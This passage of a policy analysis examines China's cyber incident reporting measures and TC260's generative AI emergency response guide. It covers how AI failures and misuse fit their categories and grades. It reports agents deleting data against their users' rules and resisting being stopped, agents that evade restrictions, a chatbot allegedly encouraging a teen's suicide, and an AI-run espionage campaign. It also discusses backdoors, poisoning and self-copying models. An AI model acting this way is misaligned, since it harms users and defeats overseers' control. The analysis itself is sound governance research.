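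The condition on unlawful content has a narrower gap. It applies only when someone has attacked and tampered with a website or platform, so a chatbot that produces the same content without an attack does not meet it, even if a million people read the result. This case, too, could be covered only by the general clause.

Most fraud against individuals does not have to be reported either. CMS reads the definition of an incident as excluding personal matters such as cyber fraud.

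The numerical thresholds therefore make it easy to grade AI incidents that stop a service, expose a database or cause a measurable financial loss. If an incident badly injures a few people or slightly misleads many, its grade depends on how an official or a company lawyer interprets a general clause.

### Penalties

The measures leave fines to other laws, most directly the Cybersecurity Law, which the National People's Congress Standing Committee amended in October 2025. Article 27 of that law requires operators to report incidents, and Article 61 sets the penalties for failing to do so.

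Before the amendment, the authorities could fine an operator only if it refused to correct a violation or the violation harmed cybersecurity. As JETRO explains, they can now fine it for the violation alone, and refusal or harm raises the amount. If the consequences are serious, such as a large data leak, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for a responsible individual. DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025) attributes the increase partly to a wish to match the penalties in China's two data laws.

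The maximum fine can be much higher when personal information is involved. Zhong Lun warns that a breach of the measures may also violate the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. The authorities can also suspend a business, revoke its licence or bar responsible individuals from senior positions.

The measures call for heavier penalties if an operator reports late, leaves out an incident or lies about it, and serious harm results. An operator may receive a lighter penalty, or none, if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. An operator that is unsure of the grade therefore has a reason to report, since it could lose this leniency by wrongly guessing Level 4.

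Since 1 October 2026, the police have had clearer powers to check whether network operators and data processors meet their legal security duties. Under Ministry of Public Security rules described by Xinhua, police inspect these organisations online and on site, and can then order corrections, send warning letters or impose penalties.

### What the amended Cybersecurity Law says about AI

Neither the fourteen articles of the reporting measures nor the grading guide mentions AI. The Cybersecurity Law now does, in Article 20, which is new in the amended version. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), some members of the Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to the rapid development of AI.

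Under Article 20, the state supports basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, and promotes the development of data resources and computing power. It is also to improve ethical norms for AI, strengthen risk monitoring and assessment, and tighten safety supervision. CSET, which translated the amended law, describes the new language as state support for AI, including its use in cybersecurity and the security of AI programs.

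JETRO calls the article a statement of principle that creates no direct legal obligations for most businesses, which agrees with Concordia AI's reading. A regulator that wanted to require AI incident reports could later cite the passage on risk monitoring as support. For now, an AI company has to report an incident under Article 27 because it operates a network, just as an online shop does.

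## How has the standard already been adapted to generative AI?

TC260's generative AI guide applies the incident standard's categories, severity factors and four levels to chatbots, image generators and similar services. It adds incidents specific to AI, such as tampering with a model, and a four-phase procedure for handling them. The main incidents it leaves out are AI systems escaping their operators' control and most forms of dangerous misuse.

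The guide's full Chinese title is 网络安全标准实践指南——生成式人工智能服务安全应急响应指南. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) translates the second half as "Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". According to Digital Policy Alert, TC260 wrote the guide to help implement the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the CAC's 2023 rules for generative AI offered to the public. The guide is for companies that provide such services and departments that respond to incidents.

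The word "services" probably limits the guide's scope. If a model causes trouble during training, before anyone outside the company can use it, there is no public service to suspend or repair.

### Ten categories or three

Published accounts differ on how many kinds of incident the guide recognises. Zhang and colleagues count ten, as does the regulatory news service MLex in *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Concordia AI describes three: content security, data security and cyberattacks.

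The two counts are probably compatible, since most likely all ten of the incident standard's categories apply and the guide develops three of them for AI. LexisNexis's summary, which follows the guide most closely on this point, lists content, data and cyberattack incidents "among others" and attributes the method to section 5.1 of the standard.

Reports on the draft support this. MLex's *China's TC260 issues draft guidelines for generative AI security-emergency response* (2024) counted ten types and named the same three as examples. Werner's *China’s New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (2024), a post for the audit firm BABL AI, listed only those three. Both describe the same draft, so the disagreement can't come from a change between versions.

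A list of only three categories would not cover incidents in which nobody has attacked the service, leaked its data or received a harmful answer. For example, a cooling fault that shuts down a chatbot's servers counts as an equipment failure, and an engineer releasing the wrong version of a model counts as an improper operation.

Still, none of these summaries gives an AI example for the other seven categories. A provider would have to rely on the incident standard's descriptions, which cover IT systems in general.

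### The AI incidents it names

Concordia AI gives the fullest list of incidents. The illustrations in the last column are hypothetical.

| Type | Incidents named in the guide | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Content security | Harmful or illegal output, including techniques for cyberattacks, hacking or data theft | A chatbot explains how to break into a company's mail server. |
| Data security | Data leaks, data tampering and data poisoning | Someone plants false pages in the material a model learns from. |
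| Cyberattacks | Model tampering and denial of service | An intruder alters a model so that it recommends one firm's products. |

Zhang and colleagues adapt the standard by adding backdoors and AI-generated cyberattacks to its classification. A backdoor in a model is a hidden response to a trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write safe code until a certain phrase appears in the request, and then insert a flaw that the attacker knows how to exploit.

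The incident standard needed little adaptation to cover several of these incidents. It already had a sub-category for data poisoning, and flooding a chatbot with requests until it stops working is much like flooding a shop's website. Model tampering is less familiar. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and an intruder who changes some of them can alter its answers without causing an outage or a visible error.

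The guide makes a bigger change by listing harmful output as a type of incident. The incident standard's definition leaves it unclear whether harmful text from a chatbot that is running normally counts as an incident. Under the guide, it does count for generative AI services, at least for companies that follow the guide.

The guide also seems to cover a wider range of harmful content than the incident standard. According to Concordia AI, the guide relies on definitions in existing national AI standards. The most likely source is the April 2025 standard on generative AI services, which Zhang and colleagues describe as covering 31 risks, including discrimination, unfair commercial conduct and violations of individual rights. The incident standard's content category has no sub-category for discrimination, but Werner reports that the draft guide's case studies included biased or discriminatory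 output, so TC260 apparently meant the guide to cover it.

Hacking advice from a chatbot is a content security incident because of what the model wrote, regardless of what the user does with it. If a user follows the advice and breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital would record a network attack and the chatbot's provider would record a content security incident.

A single provider can face the same problem. Suppose someone publishes false web pages about a painkiller, a company collects them as training data for its health chatbot, and the chatbot begins to recommend twice the safe dose. This is a data security incident (data poisoning) if classified by its cause, but a content security incident (false information) if classified by its result.

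The choice matters because, according to Digital Policy Alert, providers should prepare separate measures for each category and level. Under a data security plan, engineers might look for the poisoned pages, while under a content plan they might begin by blocking the answers. The company needs to do both and should block the answers first.

### How it grades them

According to MLex, the guide grades an incident by the importance of the affected AI services and data, the seriousness of the business loss and the level of social harm. The incident standard uses the same three factors, which the guide applies to AI services.

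The four levels are also the same, but Concordia AI gives examples for only the top two. The table shows these examples beside the CAC grading guide's figures for leaks of personal information.

| Level | Example from the generative AI guide | People affected by a leak, under the CAC's grading guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (particularly major) | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security | At least 100 million |
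| 2 (major) | A mass leak of sensitive personal data | At least 10 million |
| 3 (relatively major) | None given | At least 1 million |
| 4 (general) | None given | Usually fewer than 1 million |

A provider could grade the same incident differently under the two documents. If a chatbot exposed 500,000 people's conversations about their illnesses, the company might reasonably call this a mass leak of sensitive data, which is Level 2 in the generative AI guide. Based only on the number of people affected, it would be Level 4 in the CAC's guide, although a general clause on threats to society could raise the grade. A company with a legal duty to report would have to use the CAC's guide.

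For content incidents, the grade may depend almost entirely on social harm. The health chatbot's customers can still log in, and the company has lost little money. If the guide combines the factors as the 2007 version of the incident standard did, a small business loss results in Level 4 even when the affected service is particularly important. Only social harm could then lead to a more severe grade.

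That relies heavily on the factor that is hardest to measure. The company can count how many users asked about the painkiller, but it may not know how many followed the advice, or how many of those fell ill. The 2007 social scale would help little, since a dozen poisonings in a dozen cities might not cause panic or unrest.

The Level 1 example is also hard to reconcile with the reporting measures. A company whose chatbot has not been hacked could identify a Level 1 content incident under the generative AI guide, but find that none of the CAC's numerical thresholds for unlawful content applies and that the reporting form has no box for it.

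### From preparation to review

The emergency procedure has four phases: preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review and improvement. Zhang and colleagues call the last phase "recovery and reconstruction", as China's Emergency Response Law does. But in Digital Policy Alert's account, recovery belongs to the response phase, and the last phase is for learning from the incident. This suits online services, because a company may restore a service within hours and then spend weeks investigating the incident.

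**Preparation.** A provider sets up an incident response team, writes plans and escalation procedures, trains its staff and holds drills. Much of this is ordinary incident management. LexisNexis notes that the guide lists the main actions and that the detailed management measures follow section 5.2 of GB/T 20985.1-2017, an older national standard.

The technical preparations are more specific to AI. Digital Policy Alert mentions a knowledge base of security risks and keyword libraries, alongside data protection, secure configurations and defences against network attacks. Concordia AI also mentions test libraries that the provider regularly updates.

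A keyword library can help a service block prohibited topics, but it would probably miss the health chatbot's error, since painkiller names and tablet counts are ordinary in medical answers. A test library would have a better chance of catching the error if it included questions about doses and the company ran the tests after each update.

**Monitoring and early warning.** The provider monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as the traffic on its systems, in real time with automatic alerts. For example, inputs may show a user trying to get hacking instructions, an unexpected change in the parameters may point to tampering, and a surge in traffic may be the start of a denial-of-service attack.

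The health chatbot's errors would be hard to detect this way. Its users are asking normal questions, its traffic is normal, and its parameters changed because the company itself updated the model. Only the outputs are wrong, and a monitoring system would need some medical knowledge to flag them.

To respond to an incident, staff assess and grade it, activate the relevant plan and investigate. They then contain the problem, restore the service and test it. Concordia AI lists suspending the service and retraining the model among the containment measures.

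Suspending a service is much faster than retraining its model, and the operator can suspend only part of it. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people after a problem with the content. Zhang and colleagues cite this as an example of a company restricting access during a comparatively minor incident. The health chatbot's operator could similarly block questions about medicines within minutes, while its engineers remove the false pages and retrain the model.

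Many providers cannot retrain the model, however, because it belongs to another developer. They can suspend their own service, add a filter or switch to a different model, but they depend on the developer to correct the original. Meanwhile, other companies using the same model may be giving out the same advice.

**Review and improvement.** After the incident, the provider audits what happened, shares the lessons, and updates its plans, manuals and training. This phase also includes regular evaluations and simulation exercises. The health chatbot's operator might add questions about doses to its test library and check the sources of new training data more carefully.

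### When providers should report

According to Digital Policy Alert, incidents at Level 3 and above call for immediate reporting, and less severe incidents call for routine reporting. The CAC's reporting measures, which took effect about six weeks after TC260 published the guide, use the same dividing line.

Concordia AI describes the guide as requiring companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. The guide does include this requirement, but the description could mislead readers about its legal force because the guide is voluntary. The legal duty to report comes from the reporting measures and the laws behind them.

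The guide provides for routine reports of Level 4 incidents, which most lawyers think the measures exempt. These reports could be valuable for AI. If a model gives dangerous advice to a few users of each of thirty services, each provider might see only a minor incident, but a regulator that received all thirty reports could spot the common cause.

### What changed from the draft

TC260 consulted on the draft from 18 to 31 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. Companies and researchers had only two weeks to comment on a document with some technical detail. The final version followed almost nine months later.

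The later version kept the draft's basic design of ten categories, three severity factors, four levels and four phases. There is no sign in the published accounts that TC260 added loss of control or AI agents as separate kinds of incident, although the national emergency plan and Xi's Politburo speech both came between the two versions.

The examples of Level 1 incidents may have changed between the draft and the final version. In Werner's account of the draft, a Level 1 incident could involve manipulated AI models or harmful content that disrupts public safety. In Concordia AI's account of the final version, the example is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. A shift from public safety to national security would matter because it could make the highest grade harder to reach for an incident that injures people without threatening the state. But this is weak evidence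 of a change, since Werner and Concordia AI may have picked different examples from similar lists.

Werner also describes a case study in the draft that resembles the health chatbot case. An AI system produced misleading medical information, and those responsible acted quickly to correct it and stop it spreading. Accounts of the final version don't mention this case study. It would be useful to keep because it involves a risk to people's health without an intruder or a leak.

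### Is it mainly about content control?

Trivium China, a policy research firm, headlined its report on the guide *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), but acknowledged in the text that the guide addresses a range of risks, including misinformation and cyberattacks.

The headline is too narrow to describe the whole guide. Two of the three incident types that the guide covers in detail concern data and cyberattacks, and measures such as response teams, drills and secure configurations are useful for all three. A foreign company with no interest in Chinese censorship could use much of the procedure.

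But content is prominent. The known Level 1 example is about misinformation, and the technical preparations include keyword libraries. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* finds a similar priority in China's generative AI standards as a group and interprets this as reflecting the leadership's concern that these tools could produce material the Communist Party finds objectionable.

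The content category therefore mixes very different harms. It would cover a chatbot criticising the Party, discriminating against job applicants or teaching a user to steal data. Readers could learn little about safety from statistics on "AI content incidents" unless the figures were broken down by sub-category.

### Is it a plan for AI emergencies?

Zhang and colleagues describe the guide as China's first attempt at a structured emergency response playbook for generative AI. That description seems fair for a company that runs a chatbot, because the guide connects incident grading to a plan, a response team, containment measures and a report, which the incident standard alone does not do.

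The guide offers much less guidance on the catastrophes that Zhang and colleagues mainly consider, in which AI helps someone build weapons of mass destruction, or evades its creators' control and gathers resources for itself. Concordia AI finds only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guide, and none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse.

TC260 was aware of these dangers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a TC260 document of February 2024 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in the same month as the final guide, made preventing loss of control a principle. The guide seems to omit these dangers because it deals with incidents that today's services already have, while the framework discusses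 possible future ones.

Concordia AI is nevertheless optimistic that the guide can serve as a base, because it expects companies to build response capacity and reporting channels that they could later use for more extreme risks. Some of the procedure would carry over. A company that has practised suspending its chatbot and knows whom to call at the regulator is better prepared for a model that starts attacking other computers.

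Other parts of the guide would be harder to apply to loss of control. A provider can suspend a model only on machines it controls, so if the model has copied itself to rented servers elsewhere, stopping the original service won't stop the copy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies supplying computing power watch for such copies and cut off their access to hardware. The guide is for AI service providers and incident response departments, so extending it to loss of control would require including organisations it does not now cover. Zhang and colleagues' own proposal is that developers commit in advance to safety measures for particular dangerous capabilities.

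### Signs of use in 2026

There is little public evidence that companies have used the guide. CSET wrote in December 2025 that it was unclear how closely Chinese AI companies would follow the generative AI standards as they rushed to develop new models.

OpenClaw, the AI agent that CNCERT had warned about, was an early test. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. In March 2026 the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association, advised organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour in real time and to shut down, trace and correct any problem at once. Zhang and colleagues, who discuss both the guide and OpenClaw, see a parallel between these measures and emergency response, but don't report anyone using the guide to classify or grade an OpenClaw incident.

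Police inspections in 2026 provide more recent evidence. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau had local police check AI models and services already on the official register. National Business Daily reported on 6 December that the police had found weaknesses in information security, network security and data security. These correspond closely to the guide's three main types of incident. Most operators were still putting most of their resources into making models "say fewer wrong things", and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data.

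This suggests that Trivium China's phrase "content control" describes companies' behavior better than it describes the guide. A provider that had fully adopted the guide would also have been monitoring its data, its systems and the model itself. But the bureau's notice does not mention the guide, so it doesn't show whether companies tried to follow it and failed or never tried.

The bureau also criticised companies that buy security equipment without using it and announce rules without carrying them out. It warned that if a company cannot prove it followed its own rules, inspectors may treat those rules as evidence of poor management. This could give a voluntary guide some indirect legal weight. For example, if a company copies the guide's emergency plan into its own manual but never holds a drill, inspectors might count the plan against it.

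The bureau also says that companies building on someone else's model must complete their own registration and security assessment, even if the underlying model is already registered. This is because a company that offers an application to the public is itself a service provider. Such a company would therefore also need its own emergency plan, even though the model's developer may be the only one able to fix the fault.

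Exercises and published investigations would provide better evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses how well prepared authorities are for AI risks, looks for an emergency plan or procedure that covers AI, coordination between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and reviews after incidents. The guide helps with the first, but whether Chinese providers and regulators can work together under pressure depends on the others.

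TC260 has continued to publish on AI but, as far as is publicly known, has not revised the guide. In January 2026 it released a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents and another on grading AI risks. Its preface describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "executing tasks", and warns that self-improving systems could develop in ways people neither foresee nor control.

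The framework's grades are for risks, while the guide's are for incidents. An agent with access to a bank's payment system could have a high risk grade for years without causing an incident. If it then made a wrong payment of a few hundred yuan, the incident might be only Level 4.

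## Can failures of AI behaviour be classified and graded?

An AI agent can delete a company's records without any intrusion or broken component. Such a behavioural failure is fairly easy to grade under the incident standard when the loss is data, service time or money. Choosing a category is harder, because each plausible category implies a different cause and a different responsible party. When a chatbot's answers harm a person, it is doubtful whether the event counts as a cybersecurity incident.

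### What Chinese agencies warned of

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that spread through Chinese companies in early 2026, is the obvious test case. Users let it read their files, run commands and install plug-ins so that it can carry out tasks on its own. The industry ministry's vulnerability database, known as NVDB, first warned about it on 5 February. Between 10 and 13 March, four official bodies published fuller warnings, and each described at least one way the agent could cause harm without an attacker:

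- CNCERT warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and permanently delete emails or core production data, according to the full text in Huanqiu's *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* (2026).
- NVDB considered agents that trade on financial markets. In its list of "six dos and six don'ts", it warned that without an emergency stop an agent could go out of control and keep placing orders. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) dates the list to 11 March.
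- A national research centre for industrial information security warned that an agent on a factory's control computers could ignore valid commands and issue wrong ones, which might stop a production line or damage equipment. Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026) carries this text.
- The Ministry of Public Security's network security notification centre called the agent's behaviour "uncontrollable" and said it could exceed its permissions, disregard its user and delete data. The centre counted about 23,000 active OpenClaw installations on the internet in China.

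These four warnings are mostly about attackers. The notification centre, for example, reported malicious code in 336 of 3,016 plug-ins. None of the warnings gives a category or grade from the incident standard, understandably, since they describe risks rather than particular incidents.

The authorities responded mainly by limiting what the agent could reach. NVDB advised users to give it only the permissions it needed, and to have a person approve important actions such as deleting files or sending data. The industrial centre told factories to keep it off their control networks. China Daily's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* describes later guidelines that advised individuals to install it only on dedicated or isolated machines. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by ForkLog, the official restrictions on using the agent in government bodies and state-owned enterprises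 covered work devices and extended to military families.

Software updates could not replace these limits. An expert at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology pointed out that the latest version fixed the known vulnerabilities, but the agent could still misread an instruction and delete something. The problem became less pressing in China as enthusiasm faded. Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that by September 2026 the United States had more OpenClaw installations than China.

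### What harm was documented

The best-known deletion happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted hundreds of her emails, breaking a safety rule she had set. She tried to stop it remotely but couldn't, and had to intervene at the machine itself. This account comes from *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a monitor that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles from news reports. An AI system writes the monitor's summaries, so some details may be wrong.

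The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) includes a report of lost hard-drive data and lists a Chinese article with a headline about who pays when a "cyber secretary" causes trouble.

There is less evidence of such failures in China. CNCERT said serious risks had already appeared, but wrote only that the agent "may" delete data. The OECD monitor's entry on Chinese incidents, *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026), describes data leaks, fraud and attackers taking control of systems. These are mostly familiar cybersecurity incidents that happen to involve an AI agent.

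### Which category fits?

Suppose a Chinese delivery company asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database, and the agent deletes every entry. The logs show no intruder or hidden instructions. At least four of the standard's categories could apply.

| Category and sub-category | What it implies about the cause | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure: technical failure | The software has a defect. | The developer of the agent or the model |
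| Improper operation: misoperation | Someone used the system wrongly. | The employee or the company |
| Abnormal behaviour: abnormal access | Nobody knows the cause yet. | Nobody yet |
| Data security: data loss | Nothing | The company, as holder of the data |

The case for **technical failure** is that the standard's definition of an incident lists software defects among the causes. A defective program usually departs from its specification, and engineers can find and repair the faulty code. But a language model has no line of code that tells it to delete a customer database. It is also unclear whose software would be defective, because OpenClaw and the model that interprets the instructions are separate products. A notice on a Chinese university's website, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, warns that errors are especially noticeable with small or old models, so part of the fault might lie with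 whoever chose the model.

CNCERT's wording supports classifying the deletion risk as **misoperation**. It called the risk 误操作, the standard's term for an accidental error by an operator. CNCERT helped to draft the standard, but it was probably using the word in its everyday sense. It also attributed the risks to improper installation and use, which makes users responsible. That is fair if an employee gave the agent administrator rights against company policy, but much less fair to someone like Yue, who set a safety rule and then tried to stop the agent.

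The same category has a sub-category for abuse of permissions, which resembles the official warnings about agents that exceed their authority. But the delivery company had given its agent the right to delete records, so the agent went against the employee's wishes without exceeding its technical permissions.

The **abnormal behaviour** category has a fitting name, but its only named sub-categories are unusual access and unusual traffic. An agent that logs in with its owner's password and uses the ordinary delete function may not look unusual.

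**Data loss** fits best, since everyone can agree that the records are gone. The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents similarly defines an incident by what happened to the data and whom this harmed, without listing causes. However, the company's report would be filed alongside reports of burnt-out disks and mislaid backups. The incident standard, *GB/T 20986-2023* (2023), is meant partly to make incident data easier to collect and analyse, according to its introduction, but a regulator could not tell from the category alone how often AI agents destroy data.

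### Grading the deletion

Grading the incident is easier. If the company's system is "important" and the deletion stops deliveries for three days at a huge but bearable cost, the incident is Level 3 under the 2007 rule. If engineers restore the database from a backup within minutes, it is Level 4. Under the CAC's grading guide, a direct loss of 5 million yuan would also point to Level 3, and the company would have four hours to report. The grades and the reporting deadline would be the same if a careless employee or a hacker had deleted the records.

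The incident with Yue's emails would be Level 4 if it happened to a private user in China, because the agent damaged data and harmed only one person.

NVDB's trading example is less straightforward. If an agent places thousands of unwanted orders and loses 20 million yuan, the loss reaches the CAC's threshold for Level 2. But the definition also requires harm to a system, its data or its applications, and it is unclear whether the agent caused any. The trading software worked, and its records of the orders are accurate. A regulator could reasonably say that an agent harms a business application by misusing it, but a company that did not want to report the incident could argue the opposite.

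If an agent's wrong command injured workers in a factory, the cybersecurity grade would reflect the stopped production line but not the injuries. Those would fall under the State Council's 2007 regulation on workplace accidents, which uses the same four level names but grades accidents by deaths, serious injuries and direct economic loss. An accident is relatively major if it causes at least three deaths, major if it causes at least ten, and particularly major if it causes at least thirty.

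### A death after conversations with a chatbot

In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to sources of help.

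Suppose the same thing happened with a Chinese chatbot, and investigators confirmed the parents' account. The harm would clearly be grave. But the servers ran normally, nobody stole or altered any data, and the application produced text, as its makers intended. On an ordinary reading of the definition, this would not be a cybersecurity incident.

Output that encourages self-harm could be classified as an incident in two ways. One is to treat harmful output as damage to the business application, which requires a very broad reading of the definition. The other is to rely on TC260's generative AI guide, which lists harmful output as a content security incident. The April 2025 standard on generative AI services supports the second approach, since its list of risks includes danger to people's physical and mental health. The incident standard has no content sub-category for encouraging self-harm,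 so the provider would have to choose "infringement of rights" or "other".

Content incidents have no box on the CAC's reporting form, and they are also the incidents that Chinese organisations are most likely to handle separately. Northwest A&F University's emergency plan, adopted in March 2026 and based partly on the incident standard, leaves them to other rules. In December 2025 the CAC separately proposed rules for human-like AI services that would require a person to take over a conversation if a user talked about suicide.

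If the event does count as an incident, the death is Level 4 under the 2007 rule, the same grade as Yue's deleted emails, because the provider lost almost nothing and the harm fell on particular individuals.

Officials could raise the grade under the CAC guide's general clause on the public interest. A public outcry would give them an obvious reason to do so, but the grade would then partly measure publicity. Two identical deaths could be graded Level 4 and Level 2 because only one family spoke to the press.

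The workplace scale would not solve this, since it also puts a single death at its lowest level. That may be acceptable for deciding which level of government takes command, but it is a poor guide to how urgently a provider should change its chatbot, because the same model may be having similar conversations with many other users. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends weighting severity by the setting, the people affected and the nature of the content, as well as by the number of records. Under that approach, giving a suicidal teenager dangerous advice would rank far above getting a trivia question wrong.

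### When the cause is spread out

In both cases, an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect, and better category names would not remove that difficulty. Microsoft explains on its security blog that harmful behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's context and the documents the model retrieves.

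The loss of the delivery company's database is an example of this. Developers trained the model to finish tasks without asking many questions. The employee wrote "clean up the customer list" and only mentioned duplicates later. The agent's software shortened the conversation to fit the model's limited working memory and lost that detail. An administrator had given the agent permission to delete records, and nobody had switched on human approval. Changing any one of these could have saved the database, so each could arguably be called the cause.

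Ordinary accidents have several causes too. A train crash may involve a worn brake, a tired driver and a badly placed signal. Investigators can measure the brake and inspect the signal, but they have much less insight into why a model chose one action over another. "We don't understand why they do what they do," the computer scientist Justin Cappos said of AI agents in NYU's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress*.

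Repeating the event may not help, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an agent wrongly deletes files once in every thousand runs, a hundred test runs will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Engineers would need roughly 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Checking a repair is difficult for the same reason, so Microsoft recommends monitoring the system for a period after each fix instead of relying on a single test.

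This also affects the category. An agent can delete the same files because it misread an instruction or because it followed one that an attacker hid on a web page. If the company kept no detailed log of what the agent had read, investigators may be unable to tell a misoperation from a network attack.

The reporting measures are poorly suited to such uncertainty because they require the operator's final report to cover causes and responsibility. An honest report on an AI failure might have to list several contributing factors and estimate how often the failure will recur.

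### Many small harms

An incident standard also assumes that an incident happens to a particular system at a particular time and then ends. AI failures can instead consist of many small harms with no clear beginning.

Suppose that over a year one in twenty of the 23,000 OpenClaw installations in China destroys data worth 5,000 yuan. The total loss is 5.75 million yuan, above the CAC's threshold for Level 3. But 1,150 different owners each suffer a separate Level 4 loss, so probably nobody has to report anything.

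The CAC's guide has no rule for adding up the losses. Doing so would be easiest to justify if they had one identifiable source, such as a faulty update released on a certain day. Microsoft gives a similar example, in which a gap in a safety filter produces thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. A regulator could treat that gap as one incident that lasted until the company closed it. A general tendency to misread instructions is harder to treat as one incident, because it was there from the first day, it varies with the model and the settings, and no repair clearly ends it.

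Harm to chatbot users can be even more diffuse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, and ChatGPT may have helped many. But if a change to the model made its answers slightly worse for this group, some people could suffer serious harm without any one conversation standing out.

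In September 2026, China's Ministry of State Security commented on OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' website during test tasks. It said that a single agent crossing the line might be controllable, but that large numbers of agents teaching one another to evade restrictions had breached AI's safety boundaries (Global Times, *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, 2026). The incident standard has no comparable way to grade many minor events together as one serious incident.

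### Can officials grade the harm and ignore the cause?

A defender of the standard could reply that most of these difficulties concern classifying incidents rather than grading them. Officials can grade an earthquake by the damage it did, even if geologists disagree about the fault. Similarly, they can grade the deletion of a database by its cost and the length of the outage, even if engineers disagree about why the model deleted it.

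This is right for the delivery company, and it matters because the grade determines whether the company has to report within hours. The company can disconnect the agent, restore a backup and call the regulator without knowing why the agent deleted its records, so uncertainty about the category should not delay these steps. Microsoft likewise advises responders to contain the harm before they investigate.

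The reply works less well for the chatbot. Drafters could add deaths and injuries to the scales without any theory of why models fail, but someone would still have to decide whether the chatbot's answers contributed to the death. A log entry links the deleted records to the agent, but a suicide usually has many contributing causes, and the family and the company may dispute the chatbot's part for years. Officials will have to either grade the incident at once on a suspicion or wait for a court's decision, which will come far too late.

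Small harms are also a problem for the reply, because officials need some view of the cause to decide which harms to count as one incident. The 1,150 deletions add up to a Level 3 loss only if they share a source. Unless officials judge that they do, they have no more reason to combine the deletions than to combine every disk failure in China.

A scale that grades incidents by their consequences also measures only the harm done so far. That is usually enough for a burnt-out disk, because replacing the disk fixes the problem. But an AI agent that deleted one person's emails may be running in a factory with the same model and permissions. How likely it is to do something similar there depends on why it deleted the emails.

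## Can misuse of AI be classified and graded?

Misuse is easy to classify from the victim's side. If an attacker breaks into a company's network, the company has suffered a network attack, whether the attacker wrote the code or had an AI system write it. The AI provider's role is harder to classify, because its service worked as designed and its own network is intact, while the harm fell on another organisation or on the public. An official can grade the damage to each victim, but has no obvious way to record that the same AI tool was used against thirty victims.

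### Whose incident is it?

The reporting measures imply, but do not explicitly state, that the victim must report the incident. In CBL Translations' English text, an operator must assess and report an incident once it becomes aware of it. Read very literally, that could include an incident on someone else's network. This reading is unlikely because the official report form, as translated by Yang (2025) in *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, includes a question about the entity "where the incident occurred". For a break-in, that is the organisation with the damaged network.

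The form has a separate box for the reporter's own organisation, so an outsider can apparently report an incident too. The measures encourage non-governmental organisations and individuals to report incidents of the more severe grades. An AI provider might report an incident this way, but it is not required to.

The suppliers' duty to tell operators about incidents does not help either, because the company whose model an attacker used is not the victim's supplier and may not know who the victim is.

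The provider's clearest duty comes from Article 14 of the CAC's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal with its service must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report to the competent authority. This duty depends on what the user did, so it applies whatever the incident's grade. But Article 14 sets no deadline in hours and doesn't require the provider to categorize or grade the incident. One break-in could therefore lead to a graded report from the victim and an ungraded report from the provider about its customer, with nobody connecting the two.

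### An intrusion campaign with about thirty targets

In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic believes that a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The company closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

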